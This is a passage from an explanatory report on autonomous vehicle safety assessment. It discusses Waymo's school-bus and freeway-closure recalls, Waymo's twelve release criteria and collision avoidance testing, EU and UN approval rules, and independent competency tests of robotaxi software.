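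The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in how often vehicles passed school buses. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue an urgent software update, which reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

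Waymo was also under growing outside pressure. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says Austin's school district reported 19 illegal passings of school buses, five of them after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The Robot Report says one vehicle passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

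Some of those five vehicles may still have had the old software, but the update evidently did not end the problem. Officials in Austin reported at least three passings after the update was complete (The Washington Times, 2025), and the NTSB is investigating another from 12 January 2026.

The crash rate did not reveal the fault. In Austin, Waymo's injury rate through June 2026 was 84% below the benchmark, with no serious injuries. The absence of collisions with children is weak evidence of safety by itself, because 19 passings without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 15% per passing.

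Examining single events showed that the vehicles were breaking a law that protects children, and let engineers trace the behaviour to one software release. An aggregate measure also helped, because the engineers were investigating a rise in the rate of passings. Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and then decided on a recall. The recall report does not give those rates.

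### Vehicles that drove into closed freeway lanes

The second case began in Phoenix in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes those in early November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six vehicles drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has introduced new precautions. |
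| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16–29 June | All driverless vehicles receive new software. Freeway trips begin to resume on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three vehicles enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
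| 6 November | A vehicle tries to get past highway patrol cars that are holding back traffic in San Francisco. |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. |

Waymo said that in the May events the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update addressed both problems and made vehicles slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures.

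When vehicles entered another closure in November, the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" to the public. It cited repeated entries into zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, it noted that these had continued after the earlier restrictions and repairs. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

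Waymo then filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they involve 4,488 vehicles, and that one concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The closed-lane filing lists 11 entries and no final remedy, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo had also issued a recall in May over flooded roads. On faster roads, a vehicle might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

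Waymo's overall crash figures could not have revealed the freeway problem, because the vehicles hit nobody in the closures and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Citing the 82% figure in defence of the freeway service would therefore apply it to roads it does not cover.

The single events were much more informative because they showed that the vehicles could drive at speed towards road workers, one of the groups on Koopman and Widen's list, and led engineers to specific causes. Yet knowing those causes did not prevent the November entries. Engineers may have missed a cause, or the new closure may have differed from the earlier ones in a way the June update did not cover.

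Neither the DMV's statement nor the June recall report compares the fleet with human drivers, who also drive into closures. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the fleet increased the total risk to road workers. The DMV did not need the comparison to conclude that the vehicles had a recurring fault, but it would matter to anyone estimating how many injuries the ban will prevent or cause.

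### What a list of failures leaves out

The recall reports alone do not show whether Waymo's vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers. The June report lists 13 entries into construction zones, but not how many freeway trips the fleet made or how many closures it handled correctly. The school-bus report gives 12 citations, but not how many stopped buses the fleet encountered. Thirteen entries would be a terrible record over 100 encounters with construction zones, but might be better than most people manage over a million.

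Crash reports have the same weakness when the mileage is missing. In the data IIHS examined, Waymo vehicles had 89 crashes that people would typically report to the police, Cruise vehicles had 50, and vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10. Companies do not have to disclose how far their vehicles drive, and of these three only Waymo did, so the counts do not show which fleet was safest.

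Scenario tests do not measure total harm either. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The set contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any that an automated driving system might cause in new ways, for example after a faulty update. The results therefore do not show that deaths would fall by at least 82%.

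Ranking two systems by the number of tests they pass can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose system A fails 1 scenario in a catalogue of 100 and system B fails 10. If A's failure is hitting pedestrians who step out from between parked cars, and B's failures are minor scrapes in car parks, A will injure more people. An exposure-weighted sum would show this.

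## Approval decisions that use both kinds of evidence

A company about to release new driving software may have a predicted crash rate, thousands of scenario results and a list of known faults, and these can support different decisions. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such diverse sources is "not currently achievable", which would rule out converting everything into expected injuries and adding them up. BMW came fairly close to such a total for its traffic-jam system, but that system had a narrow ODD, and the total left out software faults. Waymo instead assesses each release against twelve criteria, and senior staff weigh the results together.

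### Waymo's twelve criteria

The criteria can be grouped roughly by what they judge, although most of them combine several kinds of judgement:

| Mainly judges | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Single events or faults | High severity assessment | Performance in foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
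| Totals | Collision avoidance testing | Results for groups of conflicts that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles |
| | Vulnerable road users | Overall performance near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Events and totals | Rules of the road | Tests of particular rules, and rates of violations |
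| Processes | System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and met the resulting requirements |
| | Cybersecurity | How staff assess and manage weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve issues above "very low" risk on time |
| | Field safety | How staff monitor vehicles in service and respond to new risks |

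The process criteria cover risks that the other evidence may not include. If a steering sensor never failed in the miles used to predict a vehicle's crash rate, the predicted rate could be excellent even though nobody had analysed what happens when that sensor fails.

Waymo also uses many measures that are not on this list. A new measure usually starts as background information and may later become a formal criterion.

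### One release with conflicting results

Suppose a new release would allow the vehicles to drive in dense fog for the first time. The results are invented:

| Criterion | Result | Target met? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Yes |
| Collision avoidance testing | Every group passes, but hidden pedestrians do so by less than before | Yes |
| Rules of the road | The vehicle fails to stop at 1 stop sign in 4,000, and the target is 1 in 10,000 | No |
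| Conservative severity estimates | One open bug delays the detection of pedestrians in dense fog, which could be fatal | No |
| Process criteria | Staff have completed all the analyses and checks | Yes |

When software has an acceptable predicted crash rate but misses a target, neither result alone determines whether Waymo releases it. According to Favarò and colleagues, a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable.

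The owner of each method reports its results, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the approval decision. The board can also limit its approval by excluding some operating conditions from the ODD, capping the fleet's mileage, dividing that mileage between cities, and introducing the software in stages.

Suppose engineers cannot rule out a fault that causes one serious injury per million miles driven in dense fog. City A has such fog during 1% of miles and city B during 10%. If the fault exists and the fleet drives two million miles, the expected number of serious injuries from it is 0.02 in city A and 0.2 in city B. Capping the fleet at one million miles would halve either figure.

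The cap lowers the expected total, but a pedestrian who meets one of the vehicles in dense fog is in as much danger as before. To protect that pedestrian, the board has to exclude dense fog or wait for a repair. Excluding fog works only if the vehicle recognises it in time.

None of these conditions helps much with the stop signs, which are on nearly every route, so the board has to either hold back the release or temporarily accept a missed target. That decision depends on judgement, because the twelve criteria include no formula for weighing a low crash rate against broken traffic rules.

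Introducing the software in stages would quickly show whether the stop-sign estimate was right. If the first 50 vehicles each drive 200 miles a day and pass one stop sign per mile, the company can expect two or three violations a day. It would learn very little about how the software performs in fog, because those vehicles would need 27 years to drive a million miles in fog in city A.

### How collision avoidance testing works

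*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo applied this criterion before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that someone else starts and that require urgent braking or swerving. They exclude sensor failures and similar faults, which Waymo examines separately.

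To choose scenarios, engineers first combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls. They discard combinations that the ODD excludes or that cannot lead to a conflict. They then compare the rest with crash records and recordings of ordinary driving, and add details that could make a conflict harder to handle, such as a blocked view or low sun.

Waymo kept the scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, that still applied, and used its driving data to identify what was different about the new areas. For example, its vehicles were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the team added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd. It also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

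The standard for comparison is a model driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time depends on how long the conflict takes to develop:

response time = *a* + *b* × development time.

The model therefore responds faster to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that drifts across slowly. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering *a*, and uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. At 40 km/h, lowering *a* by 0.1 seconds shortens the model's stopping distance by 1.1 metres.

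In some respects the model is better than any real driver. It never looks away from the conflict, and the analysts simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, then give the model credit for whichever works best. In reconstructed fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The team also uses the model to check whether the scenarios are hard enough to be informative. They run versions of the model with different response times through each group of scenarios. If the failure rates do not differ significantly, most of the scenarios are probably too easy or impossible, and the team adds others.

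The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Each group covered one type of conflict with one type of road user. In every group, Waymo's system had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model. The same requirement applied to all vehicle conflicts combined, and to all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined.

A collision counts as a serious injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury is at least 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for riders and adult pedestrians, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo's system met the standard on both counts.

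The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which the test driver had taken over. Despite its size, the catalogue did not cover 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. The team added scenarios for the gaps, but could find out how many remained only by checking the catalogue against new events.

### What a group score preserves and hides

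Grading by group prevents good results with cars from compensating for bad results with pedestrians. Within a group, however, results can still offset each other. Suppose a group of 400 scenarios with hidden pedestrians gives these invented results:

| Pedestrian | Scenarios | Collisions, model driver | Collisions, automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 360 | 45 | 25 |
| Child | 40 | 5 | 20 |
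| Whole group | 400 | 50 | 45 |

The vehicle passes the collision criterion even though it hits four times as many children as the model does. The count of serious injury events may reveal the problem because it uses a lower threshold for children, but it is also a total for the whole group.

The score also depends on the mix of scenarios. Waymo does not weight them by how often they occur, because the test is not meant to estimate a crash rate. If 30% of such conflicts on the road involved children, instead of 10% as in the test, the vehicle would collide in about 20% of all these conflicts and the model in 12.5%, so the group would fail even though the vehicle's behaviour had not changed.

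Small leads may also be due to chance. When Waymo ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score typically varied by up to 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. For a group of 400, that is 6 collisions, more than the vehicle's lead of 5 in the table.

Engineers can still trace the 20 collisions with children, because Waymo links each concrete scenario to its group and to the request that specified it. Kusano and colleagues give a real example in which a new release did worse than the previous one in a group of pedestrian crossings but still passed. The engineers looked at the individual scenarios and found that the new release braked earlier and harder, whereas the previous one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes.

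This explanation is plausible, and it could not have come from the group score alone. But the new release did have more simulated collisions, so the engineers were also using judgement to set aside an unwelcome result.

The test does not count some kinds of harm. For example, the score does not change if the vehicle brakes for a child and an uninvolved car then hits the vehicle from behind. This could matter because front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the Waymo fleet's injury crashes.

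### What public approval rules require

European and international rules also combine several kinds of evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) addresses total risk in two provisions. It requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for "the residual risk for the ODD", and it defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

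Other provisions of the same regulation concern single events, requiring the vehicle to obey traffic rules and cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD. A good overall result is therefore not enough if the vehicle cannot handle a foreseeable scenario such as a pedestrian behind a van.

The regulation also helps investigators trace events by requiring the vehicle to record the time, its position and its software version for every collision it detects. In the application for approval, the manufacturer must describe how it selected scenarios and how uncertain the results are.

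These provisions date from 2022. A March 2026 amendment changed several definitions to bring them closer to the UN rules, according to the Norwegian legal database Europalov.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, has a standard for single scenarios. Its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger in a cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the vehicle behind is 20 km/h faster, the gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres in that time. A collision that this driver would have avoided counts as preventable. Unlike Waymo's model, this model has fixed response times. Neither model depends on how often cut-ins occur.

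The global UN rules of June 2026 cover automated driving more generally. There are two versions:

- The UN Regulation is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.
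- The Global Technical Regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Both versions require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. In this respect they resemble Waymo's approach.

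A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver, the main standard, as a general comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company could therefore compare its vehicle with a model driver in each scenario, while another could compare overall crash rates.

The following table shows the level that each requirement mainly concerns:

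| Rules | Requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2022 | Acceptable residual risk for the ODD | Totals |
| EU, 2022 | Safe handling of foreseeable critical scenarios | Single events |
| EU, 2022 | Safety management over the vehicle's lifetime | Process |
| UN Regulation 157 | No cut-in collisions that a careful driver would have avoided | Single events |
| UN multi-pillar method | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Mostly single events |
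| UN multi-pillar method | Audit of the manufacturer | Process |
| UN multi-pillar method | Monitoring in service | Single events and totals |
| New UN rules | At least as safe as a careful driver | Depends on the safety case |

The authority's audit has to include the choice of scenarios. Otherwise a manufacturer could meet an event-level requirement by leaving out the difficult events. Access to scenarios the manufacturer did not select would help, and the SUNRISE project's shared search across scenario databases could make them easier to find.

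The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the first UN global regulations on automated driving systems but calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

### A test that outsiders can run

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part assessment that independent testers carry out without access to the vehicles' software.

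The first is a competency test, like a driving test for people. For each competency, such as responding to a cut-in, testers choose cases at several levels of difficulty and run each one three times, and a single collision means failure.

The testers assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they place cases closer together where the driving is harder. This is the earlier premise about classes, except that similarity is now measured as a distance. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assume that there is no hidden failure close to a passed case, and the stated confidence level of 95% is only as reliable as that assumption.

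The second part estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. In the simulation, other vehicles behave dangerously more often than on real roads, and importance sampling corrects the rate for this. Before using the simulator, the researchers checked it against five years of crashes in Michigan. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers had 3.00.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October, applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies. Five of the results were:

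| Competency | Cases | Cases with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle that cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vulnerable road user at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vulnerable road user crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |

The two crossing results closely resemble the invented German example in which a vehicle stopped for pedestrians on a crosswalk but not for one beside it. Perception errors cannot explain Autoware's failures, because the researchers bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of everyone around it. A tester who had combined the two kinds of crossing into one class would have missed the difference.

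A pass/fail verdict also does not distinguish a collision rate of 2.6% from one of 79%, so the researchers report safety margins as well. The system passed the competency of responding to a vehicle that drifts into its lane, but the researchers classed its driving before the paths crossed as aggressive in 51% of cases.

In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Unreported human crashes could explain only a small part of the difference.

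The laps also revealed individual faults. At one roundabout, the vehicle got stuck when another car was in a very specific position, and the developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. A test designed to produce a total can therefore also reveal traceable events, provided the testers keep the recordings.

The results provide little evidence about commercial robotaxis, and the researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not match a system like Waymo's. Bypassing perception also excluded any failures it would have caused. The researchers also tried the competency test on a real Tesla running Full Self-Driving, which passed all ten cases across two competencies. Even if those cases had been a random sample, passing all ten would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than 26% of such cases.

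### Whether outsiders can check the judgement

The main objection to weighing many criteria together is that a company can use a strong result to excuse a weak one. In the hypothetical release, the board could point to the low predicted crash rate and accept the failures at stop signs. An outsider might learn only that the board had approved the release. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets for the twelve criteria, arguing that industry and regulators must first discuss which measures to use. Liu and colleagues complain that the public has little access to the details of companies' test protocols.

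A rule that blocks a release for any missed target would be easier to check, but it would also block many good releases. Collision avoidance testing alone involves 70 comparisons, two for each of the 35 groups. If a good release had a 1% chance of failing each comparison by chance, independently of the others, it would fail at least one about half the time. The rule would also give companies a strong incentive to set easy targets.

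Waymo's procedure has three safeguards against excusing poor results. First, the company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. But the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, and it can approve a release that misses a target.

Independent review is the second safeguard. The safety experts who write Waymo's safety case are not the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks their work for bias. This should catch some mistakes and wishful thinking. But all these reviewers work at Waymo, so their review cannot fully meet a demand for outside scrutiny. Under the new UN rules, an approval authority or a designated assessor would review the safety case. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech.

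Monitoring in service, the third safeguard, can reveal that a prediction was wrong, and Waymo can then suspend its service. Of the three, only this one tests the board's judgement against what happens on the road, but it does so after the public has been exposed to the risk. The repeated entries into closed freeway lanes also show that a fault may not be repaired successfully even after it is found.

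Together, the safeguards make careless or self-serving approvals less likely, but they give outsiders little to check. An outside assessor could check much more if the company disclosed its targets before the tests and recorded why it accepted each result that missed a target. The assessor might still disagree with the board about the stop signs, but could at least see that the board had known about them.
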